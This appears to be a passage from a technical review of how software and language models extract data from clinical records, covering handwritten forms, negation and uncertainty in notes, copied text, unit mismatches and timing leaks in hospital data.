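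The accuracy figures leave out the worst scans. The researchers rejected 5,004 of 17,074 scans (29%) for poor quality. Most of the rejected scans were carbon copies of discharge summaries that even people could barely read.

The software still did better than manual entry. When records officers typed in the data, 84% of the documents needed a correction, compared with 33% of a sample that the software processed. Officers took seven minutes per page on average and the software took four and a half, a saving of about 36%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 50%. The two times are only roughly comparable, because the officers' time comes from workshop exercises with 16 officers and the software's from a sample of 600 records.

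### Handwritten maternity records in South Africa

Pather and colleagues used an existing maternity record without changing it. The form has nearly 200 fields, and staff squeeze in whatever doesn't fit. For instance, it has three spaces for repeat HIV tests, but a woman may need up to eight under current guidelines. The researchers first tested 17 models on four invented forms, then tested nine of those models on 49 real forms with personal details blacked out.

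Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best, with a median accuracy of 85% across all fields, but many of those fields were blank and therefore easy to get right. On filled-in fields, the two models reached 78% and 76%, respectively. The gap was much wider for dates and numbers, where GPT-5.4 scored 89% with blanks included and 39% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on filled-in dates and numbers, with 77%, though on 46 forms because three images were too large for it. In free text, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had a word error rate of 50%, which means that a person correcting its output would have to change, add or delete one word for every two on the form.

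The results also varied by section. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96% of the filled fields right in the medical history, which consists mainly of choices, but only 53% in the test results, where dates and notes are crammed into small spaces. No model exactly reproduced any entry in that section's "other" field, although many answers were close in meaning and failed only because of a missing word or degree sign.

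Models also filled in fields that were blank on paper. The best ones did this for 6% to 8% of blank fields and gave no warning when they were unsure. Models nearly always made an entry when the field for how staff had worked out the due date was blank. Pather and colleagues think the models mistook the printed options for a selection. They had also instructed the models to write "0" for an empty box in this field and in two of the other three fields with the highest rates of invented entries, which may have contributed. If the reference data left those fields empty, a "0" entered as instructed would have counted as an invention.

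Listing each choice field's permitted answers in the instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall accuracy only from 84% to 85%. But its average F1 score, calculated so that rare answers count as much as common ones, rose from 0.39 to 0.66. Rare answers, such as a stillbirth, are often the ones a registry is looking for. The paper does not report cost or time per form.

### Scanned cognitive tests in Houston

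Hsu and colleagues used 6,699 scanned files from routine care. Three annotators labelled 1,000 pages, half from a set of cognitive tests and half from a questionnaire on which parents and teachers rate a child's symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The system first identifies the type of form and then uses instructions written for that type. Pages it assigned to the wrong type scored zero.

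GPT-5.4-mini, a small and cheap model, read the ADHD questionnaires with 97.5% accuracy. On the handwritten scores of the cognitive tests, its accuracy ranged from 91% for the Montreal Cognitive Assessment to 97.5% for the Mini-Mental State Examination. Accuracy was lowest, at 69%, on the page where patients draw a clock. Much of that error came from ambiguous drawings, since a clock with two hands of equal length can show either 12:20 or 4:00. When the researchers gave the same model text from Tesseract instead of the image, its accuracy fell to 67% on the questionnaires and 28% on the cognitive pages.

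The researchers attributed 24% of the 497 errors on the questionnaires to poor scans, 20% to misread marks, 17% to values the model had invented, 8% to overwritten or corrected marks, and 5% to reading the wrong row.

To decide which pages a person should check, Hsu and colleagues ran two models and accepted a page only if both gave identical results. The models agreed on 64% of the cognitive pages, and accuracy on those was 97.5%. The 64% includes pages that were not tests and had no scores to extract. On the four types of test page, the models agreed 57% of the time.

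For 10,000 cognitive forms, the paper estimates that manual entry would take 74 hours and cost $1,480, while GPT-5.4-mini alone would take 6 hours and cost $122. Using two models, with a person handling the pages on which they disagree, would cost $722 and take 27 hours of human work. That estimate seems to assume that the models agree on 64% of pages. At 57%, the human work would be about 32 hours.

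### Ticks, numbers and free handwriting

The table compares the medical results. Software did better on ticks and choices than on free handwriting in every study that tested both.

| Forms | Ticks and choices | Dates and numbers | Free handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Tuti and colleagues | 98.9% (F1) | 95.7% read exactly | not tested |
| Houston, Hsu and colleagues | 97.5% of ADHD ratings | 91% to 97.5% of test scores | comments 77% similar to the original |
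| South Africa, Pather and colleagues | 91% (F1, best model) | 77% of filled fields (best model) | word error rate of 50% (best model) |
| Germany, Schäfer and colleagues | 92.0% | not tested | not tested |

A tick box has two possible states and a cognitive test score has a handful of possible values, so a model that is given the options can rule out most mistakes. A date has many more possible values, and South African staff sometimes write it vertically across several boxes. Free text has no fixed list of options, and in Houston about a quarter of the comments that the model returned did not exist.

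The researchers measured different things on different forms, so the rows do not rank the systems. Scoring rules alone can also change the results. In *MedDocBench*, a test of 12 models on clinical forms in two languages, the models' scores moved by 0.13 to 0.46 depending on whether differences in spelling, units and field names counted as errors. How well a model transcribed a page also did not reliably predict how well it filled in defined fields.

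### Errors per form

Most of these figures are averages per field, and the chance of an error is higher for a whole form. If software reads each field correctly with probability *p*, and errors in different fields are independent, a form with *n* fields is free of errors with probability *pⁿ*. For a form with 40 fields, 99% accuracy per field gives 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so about one form in three contains at least one error. At 95% accuracy, 87% of forms contain an error.

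The Kenyan pages had at least 40 fields, and 33% of the sampled documents needed correction. That is the share expected for 40 fields at 99% accuracy per field if errors are independent. The match is partly coincidence, because one bad scan or one hurried writer can spoil several fields on the same form. If the errors in Kenya had been independent, about four in five of the affected forms would have had just one error, but the median was two. At the same accuracy, clustered errors affect fewer forms. With 40 fields and 99% accuracy, the share of forms with an error could range from 1%, if every field on those forms were wrong, to 40%, if no form had more than one error.

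How much reading errors matter depends on how the data are used and on the kind of error. A predictive model that needs five fields from a form would receive all five correctly for 95% of patients if each field were read with 99% accuracy and errors were independent. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) object to a single accuracy figure for handwritten prescriptions because it treats an invented drug and a misread dose as equally bad. They scored models on four separate measures, and no model was best on all of them. *RAPTOR+* (2026), a system for scanned urgent referrals for suspected bowel cancer, marks where on the page each value came from, so a reviewer can check it without searching the whole form.

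## Why clinical free text is hard to process

Typed notes need no character recognition, but software still has to interpret them. Clinicians write for colleagues who know the patient, the ward and the specialty, so they leave out what those colleagues can infer. Large language models can now infer much of this missing information, but in tests from 2025 and 2026 they still often misjudged how certain a statement was, when something happened and which of several documents to trust.

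### Shorthand, misspellings and abbreviations

Clinical notes often lack verbs, subjects and any link between one fact and the next. Jantscher, Gunzer and colleagues (2023), in *Information extraction from German radiological reports*, call this telegram style and attribute it to lack of time. One finding from their Austrian head scans reads in full "Keine rezente Blutung" ("No recent bleeding"). That is clear enough, but a ward note such as "chest pain overnight, GTN, settled" doesn't show whether the pain went away by itself or because of the GTN (glyceryl trinitrate, a drug for angina), which a cardiologist would want to know.

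A program that searches for exact words misses misspelled ones. The usual remedy is to accept near matches, but it is difficult to decide how near they should be. Jensen, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues (*Analysis of free text in electronic health records*, 2017) matched Norwegian notes to a medical vocabulary and got the best results when they allowed no more than two gaps between a word and its dictionary entry. With a looser rule, a program starts to confuse real terms. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" differ by only a couple of letters but have opposite meanings.

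Language models generally cope with misspellings because they use the surrounding words, but dense strings of numbers and symbols can still cause errors in the small models that hospitals run on their own computers. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven such models on turning notes into structured data. A frequent fault was a missing quotation mark around a blood pressure such as 128/68, which means the next program can't read any of the output. Without a list of what to extract, 60% to 100% of outputs were readable in the best of three formats, depending on the model. The study didn't check whether the extracted values were correct.

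Abbreviations are hard to process because the same letters can stand for several things. In the test material of *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), "PAC" means "post anesthesia care" in one place and "picture archiving communication" in another. A doctor can tell which is meant from the topic or the department. *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping* describes software that also uses the department. If a note comes from cardiology, the software expands "PCI" to "percutaneous coronary intervention", the reopening of a narrowed heart artery, and otherwise it looks further.

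Larger models are better at working out what clinical abbreviations mean. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, the version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got the "post anesthesia care" sense of PAC right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for the version with 65 billion. Today's leading models are much stronger than either, so widely used abbreviations are probably a minor problem for them. Abbreviations that one ward has made up are harder, because their meaning may not appear in any text the model has learned from. For *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning*, eleven medical graduates spent three months marking and explaining the abbreviations in 1,102 discharge summaries.

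### Negation, doubt and relatives

In *ClinicalBench* (2026), Stinard gives the example of a sentence in which a patient denies chest pain, the patient's sister had a heart attack at 45, and the doctor will consider a statin if the patient's blood lipids stay high. A program that only lists medical terms would report chest pain, a heart attack and a statin. None of these applies to the patient, and the sentence only implies the finding that does, raised lipids.

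Researchers have worked on negation the longest. NegEx, a set of rules from 2001, looks for cues such as "no" and "denies" and marks nearby medical terms as absent. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compares it with newer methods on a 2010 collection of hospital notes in which people had labelled each condition as present, absent, possible or belonging to someone else. The table shows the scores, where 1 is perfect, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and a small Llama model that the researchers trained on notes from the same collection.

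| Kind of statement | Example | Test cases | GPT-4o | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | "became hypoxic" | 8,622 | 0.937 | 0.976 |
| Absent | "no evidence of diarrhea" | 2,594 | 0.891 | 0.975 |
| Possible | "likely embolic" | 652 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| About someone else | mother's heart attack | 131 | 0.805 | 0.943 |

NegEx scored 0.897 on absent conditions, about the same as GPT-4o. The comparison probably understates what GPT-4o could do. The data's licence forbids sending the notes to an outside service, so the researchers disguised both the personal details and the medical terms before giving the notes to GPT-4o. The researchers also work for a company that sells the competing software. Both models, including the one trained on this task, were weakest on expressions of doubt.

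In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models preserve uncertainty when they rewrite clinical text. They collected 1,200 hospital documents and used rules to find 9,184 statements with a cue such as "no", "likely", "possible" or a question mark. Three models then wrote a handover summary of each document and a plain-language version for the patient. The models left out many of the conditions. Of those they included, only 34% to 46% kept their original degree of certainty, while 38% to 45% lost the cue and were stated as fact. So "HF?" in an admission form can become "heart failure" in the summary that the next doctor reads.

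Telling the models to preserve doubt raised the best result for summaries to 63%, but the best for patient versions was still only 48%. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one statement at a time and asked how certain the statement was, the model chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. It was very good at negation (F1 of 95%) and much weaker on "possible" (67%). The models can therefore often recognise doubt that they fail to pass on. The percentages are approximate, because two of the researchers checked a sample of the statements that the rules had found and judged 82% of them correct. The results are also limited to three smaller or cheaper models from 2025.

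Statements about relatives are rare, which makes them hard to test. In the 2010 collection, they account for 131 of more than 12,000 statements. They can also mislead the people and programs that prepare the tests. Stinard generated 400 questions and reference answers from the notes of 43 patients and later found eight answers that attributed a relative's illness to the patient. In an audit of 120 questions, 56% of the reference answers had some defect.

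Even when software labels a statement correctly, the label can get lost later. Stinard notes that the research format OMOP leaves negated conditions out of its conditions table. A doctor's "no DM" is therefore missing from that table, as it would be from a form with tick boxes. His own system stores the label with each fact and selects facts by question type. On 362 questions, its accuracy was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary document search, but storing the labels without selecting by question type brought no overall gain. Stinard designed the system, the questions and the scoring, so others need to replicate the result.

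### Dates relative to the note

Clinicians rarely write a full date. They write "MRI in two weeks", "3 mos" or "2/52 ago", and the reader counts from the day of the note. Software has to find the time expression, connect it to the right event and calculate the date.

Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, tested how well language models extract planned examinations and their dates from invented outpatient notes. GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 0.96 for finding the examinations, but only 0.53 for finding them with the right date. A Llama model they had trained for the task did no better on dates. They then trained a model only to find the examination and the matching time expression, and used an ordinary calendar program to calculate the date. That combination scored 0.99 or higher. The notes came from the researchers' own generator,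 so the score would certainly be lower on real notes, but there is little reason to have a language model count days when a calendar program does it without error.

Some expressions don't give enough information to calculate a date. "Status post appendectomy" means that the patient has had their appendix removed, perhaps last week or perhaps in childhood. *UW-BioNLP at ChemoTimelines 2025* (2025), which describes software for reconstructing courses of chemotherapy, lists "status post" among the expressions that a model has to recognise as giving no exact time.

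*CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 52 discharge summaries. Each model had to put every event in a summary on a timeline and mark its date as exact, approximate, before admission or impossible to determine. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5. Several models got full or nearly full marks for finding the events and keeping their meaning, but scores for dating the events varied more: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.83, Llama 3.3 70B 3.44, and MedGemma 27B, a model specialised in medicine, 2.67.

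Two psychiatric clinicians then helped to check the Gemini timelines, which contained 15,891 events. Of these, 629 (4%) needed correction. That is a good result per event, but each timeline contained about 300 events, so there were on average 12 errors per timeline.

### Facts that depend on other documents

Clinical notes often refer to other documents without identifying them, in phrases such as "as above" or "continue antibiotics". One of the Austrian reports describes "essentially unchanged" conditions after an operation on a tumour near the cerebellum, and a reader needs the previous scan to know what those conditions are.

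Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, measured how widely evidence is scattered in patient records. They worked with American heart registries, for which trained staff answer hundreds of set questions about each patient from the record. In a pilot with three patients, a language model identified an average of 89 documents or entries per patient that might answer a question about medical history, but it could answer from only 42% of them.

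In the main study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions about the records of 25 other patients, and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones. Registry staff had already chosen which types of document the models should read for each question. Accuracy was 96% for questions such as whether the patient had received a certain drug. It was 100% for diabetes and high blood pressure but only 68% for an earlier heart attack, probably because a record may mention a heart attack that doctors suspected and then ruled out, while diabetes rarely goes away. The models were told to decline to answer when unsure, but they did so only 1% of the time.

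The models did worst on the four questions about the timing of events, with 62% correct. They got the time of arrival right 20% of the time and the time of discharge 60% of the time, so they must have averaged about 84% on the other two. Two registry specialists working separately agreed on about 98% of all answers, so a person could find the answer to most of the questions. Two of the researchers work for the company that ran the study, which sells registry services, and the other two advise it.

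### Local habits and note labels

Hospitals also record the same fact in different ways. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* (Fu, Vassilaki et al., 2022) compared how three American institutions recorded whether older patients could wash, dress and eat without help. The first used a standard sentence listing everything the patient could do, until it changed its record software in 2018 and switched to questions with answers, such as "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No". The second used therapists' templates, and the third mostly wrote ordinary prose.

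A standard negation tool failed on the question-and-answer style because it works one sentence at a time. It treated the question as a finding and never connected it to the "No" that followed. The therapists' template causes a different error. An entry such as "Bed Mobility Goal: Moderate assistance" describes what the therapist hopes the patient will manage in a week's time, but a program that searches for "moderate assistance" will record it as the patient's present condition.

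Some entries in patient records are made to meet billing requirements and don't reflect the patient's condition. Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, observed surgeons at an American teaching hospital for about 100 hours. One surgeon always ticked "moderate" as the severity for ward patients because the bill required an entry.

The labels on notes are equally uneven, and software often uses them to decide which documents to read. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *DENSE*, audited the labels in MIMIC-III, the 2016 release of the MIMIC intensive-care data. Each note has a broad category and a more specific description. All roughly 822,000 notes in the category "Nursing/other" have the same description, "Report", which also appears on X-ray, ECG and heart-ultrasound findings.

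The category "Physician" has more than 800 different descriptions, some of them misspelled, such as "Physican". "DC Plan", "Discharge Plan" and "Discharge Planning Update" all name the same kind of note. Other labels occur only once in the database, such as "Phone call to wife" and "Flumazenil Challenge", a test with an antidote to sedatives. Keerthana and Gupta used rules to sort these labels into 16 types. By their count, only 8.56% of hospital visits had a progress note, the daily note in which a doctor reviews the patient's condition. A model trained on progress notes from this database therefore leaves out more than 90% of visits.

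### How long the notes are

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. Ordinary English needs about four tokens for every three words. Clinical notes need far more, because abbreviations, numbers and units break into small pieces. In 107 notes from MIMIC-III, Neveditsin and colleagues counted an average of 2,764 tokens for a discharge summary of 1,306 words, 1,915 for a physician's note of 670 words and 1,154 for a nursing note of 490 words, or between two and three tokens per word.

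These averages give an estimate for a six-day stay like that of the man with pneumonia, assuming one physician's note a day and one nursing note per shift.

| Notes | Number | Tokens each | Tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 1 | 2,764 | 2,764 |
| Physicians' notes | 6 | 1,915 | 11,490 |
| Nursing notes | 18 | 1,154 | 20,772 |
| All | 25 | | 35,026 |

This leaves out X-ray reports, letters from other hospitals and everything in the tables. Leading models can take in that much text, but it is more than twice the limit of Phi-4, one of the small models in the same study.

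The token total for the stay depends heavily on the hospital. Nurses on an ordinary ward write less than those in intensive care. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics, the median note of any kind had 62 words, and nursing notes of that length would bring the total to about 17,000 tokens. Trainee doctors in an intensive care unit in Oregon wrote daily notes with a median of 10,690 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. Six of those would bring the total to about 55,000 tokens.

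Whole records vary even more. In Pennsylvania, the median patient's record had 4,285 words and the mean had 16,826, because a minority of patients have very long records, the longest with 6.6 million words. The patients for whom an AI summary would be most useful tend to have the longest records. Jensen and colleagues had 1,133,223 documents for 7,741 patients who had undergone abdominal surgery, an average of 146 each.

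### Copy-forward

Much clinical free text is repeated. Hospital doctors have to write a new progress note every day, and most of what was true yesterday is still true. The quickest way to write today's note is to copy yesterday's and change what is different, a practice known as copy-forward. Doctors also copy from colleagues' notes.

The Pennsylvania figures come from the largest measurement so far, *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). The study covered all 104 million notes on adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program went through each note ten words at a time and checked whether the same sequence had already appeared in that patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of all words were repeats, and the share grew from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Slightly more than half of the repeated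 text came from the same author, and the rest from someone else.

Searching notes for repeated text misses anything a doctor has reworded and counts standard phrases from shared templates as repeats. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, could separate copied text from template text in an Oregon unit because its record software stores the origin of every character. In the trainees' notes, the copied share grew from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. Most of the rest came from templates. Senior doctors, whose notes were much shorter, copied no more than before.

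Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this copying to the software rather than to individual doctors. They argue that the software imitates the paper chart, with a separate document for each author and each visit, so copying is the only way to keep important facts in view. Their data offer some support. Notes of telephone calls contain little repetition but average only 42 new words each, so a reader would have to open about a dozen to find 500 new words. Surgeons told Lee and colleagues that billing rules also lengthen notes. In one network of emergency departments, notes drafted by AI software contained less copied text, although *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* did not assess their accuracy.

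Copying becomes dangerous when a fact changes. Lee and colleagues watched a trainee discover that a note still showed a patient's feeding tube in place after its removal. The trainee had recorded the removal in the plan at the end of the note, but had copied the rest from the day before and found it tedious to check every line. In another case, a surgeon saw a note that falsely stated, based on earlier text, that staples had closed a wound. The surgeon had no time to correct it and didn't tell the author. An error can therefore stay in the record even after a reader notices it, and the next copy looks like independent confirmation.

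Copied text also no longer shows when it was written. One Oregon note reported that a patient's blood oxygen had "improved today" and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. Since somebody first typed that sentence, the oxygen had fallen and the team had restarted the drug. Similarly, "Stopped ramipril 2/52 ago" (two weeks ago) becomes wrong by another day each time it is copied into the next day's note. The record software may track which characters are copied, but this information is lost when a hospital exports the notes as plain text. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on using the tone of intensive-care notes to predict how patients will do, warns that a score based on copied text reflects yesterday's impression but is presented as today's.

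It is less certain how often copied text is wrong. Grattan and colleagues compared the copied parts of 173 trainee notes with orders, drug charts and scan reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. But 61% of the 521 errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan, which doctors can also make when typing from scratch. Only 58 errors were classed as statements that had been true and no longer were, so at most about a third of the notes contained an error of that type. Some errors in other categories were also out of date, however, such as a copied "No new imaging" after two new X-rays. A single reviewer did all the checking, and nobody checked the typed text for comparison.

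### Languages other than English

Most of the tools and test collections described here are for English, and other languages add difficulties. German and Norwegian join words into compounds. For example, "Kleinhirnbrückenwinkel" is German for the angle between the cerebellum and the pons, two parts of the brain, and a search for the whole word "Kleinhirn" (cerebellum) won't find it. Jensen and colleagues wrote a program to split Norwegian compounds into terms from their medical vocabulary. It worked best when every piece had at least five letters, but was then right only 80% of the time.

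Abbreviations need a separate dictionary for each language, and medical vocabularies are often more complete in English. *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT*, from a German group, handles this by expanding the German abbreviations, translating the notes into English, and then linking them to SNOMED CT. Each step can introduce errors that carry over to the next.

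Training material is also scarce. Jantscher and colleagues write that few collections of German clinical notes are available, mainly because the law restricts sharing them. They worked around this by training a model on unlabelled head-scan reports from their own hospital in Graz and having two experts label about 1,400 sentences. A program chose many of these sentences, favouring long ones whose wording the model predicted poorly, and training on them improved the model more than training on random sentences did. The resulting model also needed fewer new examples to adapt to the style of other X-ray and scan reports.

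In one comparison that Matheson and colleagues cite, software for extracting drugs from notes still performed worse in French than in English, with F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.82. Large language models have learned from text in many languages, which should narrow this gap.

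## Numbers, units and times from different systems

Software can read a number in a table more easily than a sentence in a note, but it still needs information about what the number refers to. The programs in a hospital information system often differ in their clocks and in the names and units they use. When a hospital combines their data, the same measurement can appear under two names, in two units, or with a time that means something different in each program.

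Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, list more than 40 such problems. Their guide grew out of a project at the university hospitals in Leuven, Belgium, to predict bloodstream infections linked to central venous catheters, tubes that end in a large vein near the heart. It covers only structured data from one hospital and doesn't measure how much each problem harms a model. The researchers admit that they fixed problems in their own project without checking this.

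### Collection, extraction and preparation

The guide divides the path of data from the bedside to the model into three stages. During collection, staff and devices enter data into the hospital's databases as part of routine care. During extraction, an engineer copies the data into a simpler set of tables, such as one for drugs and one for measurements. During preparation, a researcher turns these tables into model input, such as one row per patient per day with a fixed set of columns. A nurse can mistype a weight during collection, an engineer can overlook a table during extraction, and a researcher can attach a result to the wrong day during preparation.

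Once the model is in use, a new laboratory result or a daily schedule triggers each prediction, and the live system has to extract and prepare that patient's data again. Albu and colleagues insist that it does so exactly as in training, because the model has only learned what the data look like after those steps. If a researcher notices some heights typed in metres instead of centimetres and corrects them by hand, the training data will be right, but the live system will still give the model heights such as 1.7 centimetres, which did not occur in training. The guide therefore recommends making only corrections that a program can repeat, and leaving rare errors alone if no such rule exists. Errors that occur only in old data are an exception, since they won't appear in the live system.

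*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) describes a model that did worse in live use than on past records, partly because the researchers had developed it on a research database and the live version used other data feeds. These feeds had different codes for a patient's location. Staff had also changed some entries after the live system had read them.

### One item in several tables

Information about a patient's catheter may be spread across several systems. Intensive care may record when staff inserted and removed it, while ward staff only tick "device present" once a day and the kidney department enters dialysis catheters in its own program. Someone may also rename the catalogue entry from "central venous catheter" to "CVC". Software that checks only one system or one name can therefore wrongly indicate that the patient no longer has a catheter.

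The same observation may also be stored as a number in one system and as free text in another. For instance, an intensive care unit might record urine output in millilitres every hour, while a ward nurse types "passing urine well". If an engineer extracts only the numbers, the measurement appears to stop when the patient leaves intensive care.

Drugs usually appear in at least three places in hospital records, because ordering, dispensing and giving a drug are separate steps. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps these steps separate when it converts hospital data to standard formats. In one example, a salt-water flush for a patient's drip is listed among the administered drugs with a remark that nobody gave it. If a researcher merged the tables without reading the remark, the patient would seem to have received the flush.

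Hospital stays can be duplicated too. Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues (2026) analysed 788,127 stays at ten German university hospitals in *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*. Some entries identified the patient but not the stay, so the researchers matched them to stays by date. This is impossible when a patient's stays overlap, and they excluded 45,746 stays for that reason, out of 75,109 excluded on technical grounds. Hospital databases also contain invented patients for testing new software, and Albu and colleagues warn that these are hard to spot after extraction.

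### Units

A laboratory value needs a name, a number, a unit, a time and a source, according to *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets*. A blood glucose of 6 is unremarkable in mmol/L and life-threatening in mg/dL. Some databases store the unit only once, in the catalogue entry for the test. If the laboratory switches units and someone updates the catalogue, all the old values appear to be in the new unit.

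The stated unit can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues found a temperature column labelled Celsius whose values made sense only in Fahrenheit. In the German hospitals, the same unit appeared as "mg/dL", "mg / dL" and "mg dL⁻¹", which a program treats as three different units. The hospitals also used different codes for the same test. They identify tests with LOINC, an international vocabulary for laboratory tests and other observations, which has several codes for creatinine alone, depending on the unit, the method and the fluid tested.

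*Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson, 2026) reports that of 6.3 billion laboratory results from American cancer patients, 7.3% had no unit and only 73.1% had the unit the researchers had chosen as correct for the test. Some of the remaining units were equivalent to the chosen one.

Their software uses the value itself to repair units. If a result is in g/dL but the test normally uses mg/dL, either the number has to be multiplied by 1,000 or the "m" was left out. The software tries both and keeps the version that falls within the usual range for the test. If both versions do, it chooses the one closer to the median. Afterwards, 99.7% of the results had the unit chosen for their test. That figure only measures agreement with the software's own tables, since nobody compared the results with the laboratories'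 originals. Both researchers also work for the company that owns the database. One example in the paper converts g/L to mg/dL with a factor of 1 instead of 100. For glucose, the range check would catch this mistake, but such checks can't settle every case. *SurvBench* (2025), a program for preparing intensive-care data, has to handle weights in both pounds and kilograms, and a weight of 90 without a unit is plausible in either.

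Results with the same name and unit may not be comparable if laboratories use different methods. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* warns that a model trained on results from one method may do worse on results from another.

Some numbers aren't stored as plain numbers. A laboratory may report D-dimer, a marker for blood clots, as ">7650" because its equipment can't measure higher values. A program that accepts only digits will treat this result as missing, although it is extremely high. Albu and colleagues recommend using the limit itself, here 7650, as the value.

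### The times of one laboratory result

Suppose the emergency doctor orders a creatinine test for the 78-year-old woman with the admission form. The times and values are invented.

| Step | Time | Creatinine on record |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the test | 14:20 | none |
| Nurse takes the blood | 14:40 | none |
| Laboratory releases a preliminary result | 15:30 | 1.9 mg/dL |
| Laboratory confirms the result | 16:10 | 1.9 mg/dL |
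| Laboratory corrects the result | 18:00 | 1.4 mg/dL |

A prediction made at 15:00 may use the fact that a doctor ordered the test, but no value. A prediction at 17:00 may use 1.9, which is wrong but is what the live system would have received. A prediction may use 1.4 only from 18:00. Model inputs should therefore depend on when each result became available. The time the nurse took the blood helps establish when the outcome occurred. If the model predicts kidney injury, the blood shows the state of the kidneys at 14:40, however long the laboratory took.

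Extracted data rarely contain the whole sequence. Many databases keep only the latest value, so a researcher may receive the corrected creatinine of 1.4 with the collection time of 14:40. A model trained to make predictions at 15:00 would learn from a number that nobody had until three hours later, which Albu and colleagues call a temporal leak. If the data instead contain 1.4 with the time of the correction, the training data for 17:00 have no creatinine value, although the live system would have one. This error is safer because it doesn't make the model look better than it is. Corrections that change the value are rare, and most updates come within minutes or hours. The wait for the first result is a more common problem, and it often exceeds a day for a positive blood culture.

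Yang and colleagues store both the time an event happened and the time the information about it arrived, and let a model use an entry only after both. In one case, a nurse took blood for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission and the result arrived at 48 hours, so a model making a prediction at 44 hours must not use it. In a sample of 100 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, information about 71% of events with a recorded time became available only after the event. The standard OMOP layout has no field for the time of arrival. Some hospitals don't supply it either, and in an extract from Colorado the software had to assume it for 99.8% of these events.

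Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by training models on the records of 131,007 patients to predict death in hospital or within a day of discharge. They measured accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Ignoring availability times in training changed the AUROC by no more than 0.012, while treating diagnosis codes as known on admission did far more harm. But these models used only how often each kind of entry occurred, not the values, so a result included too early could add little more than the fact that someone had done the test. Models that use the values would probably be affected more.

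Entries that nurses make by hand have a similar delay. A nurse may look at a wound at 8:20, enter the observation at 10:13 and give 8:20 as the time. Some software fills in the planned time instead, so a task planned for 8:00, done at 9:12 and entered at 11:31 is stored as 8:00. Albu and colleagues regard a large share of times on the exact hour as a warning sign, and suggest dating such entries to the end of the shift. Boie and colleagues also list wrongly set device clocks and the change to and from summer time as sources of error. In the German project, staff entered so much information late that the researchers often couldn't tell whether a patient had received a drug before or after the suspected side effect.

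Albu and colleagues propose a simple test for leaks. A researcher runs a completed stay through the preparation program all at once, then again step by step, using only the data that existed at the time of each prediction. If the results differ, the program has used information from the future.

### Gaps caused by weekends, routines and new software

Nurses record some items less often at weekends and on public holidays because fewer of them are on duty. Hospitals also introduce software ward by ward. If the data go back to 2012 but the emergency department started using a program in 2014, the program has no data from that department for the first two years. Among the German hospitals, the share of stays with any medication data ranged from 10% to 100%, largely because some wards didn't document drugs electronically or had no connection to the server that supplied the data.

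If stable patients usually have fewer entries, a model may learn to associate few entries with low risk and so underestimate the risk of patients on Sundays, when staff record less. Albu and colleagues suggest giving the model the day of the week and plotting how often each ward recorded each item over the years. They also recommend looking for implausible gaps. For example, if vital signs are missing more often in intensive care than on ordinary wards, someone has probably overlooked a database table.

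The time of a test can also reflect how staff judged the patient's condition. Hospitals usually take blood early in the morning to have the results ready for the ward round, so a test at another hour often means that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a doctor orders a test sometimes predicts death better than the result does. The review also describes how researchers attributed daily swings in the blood glucose of critically ill patients to the body clock. Later work showed that the swings came at least partly from more frequent testing of sicker patients.

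A model that counts abnormal results is partly counting tests, because more tests produce more abnormal results by chance. Laboratories usually set the normal range to cover 95% of results, and *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* calculates that 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one value outside it.

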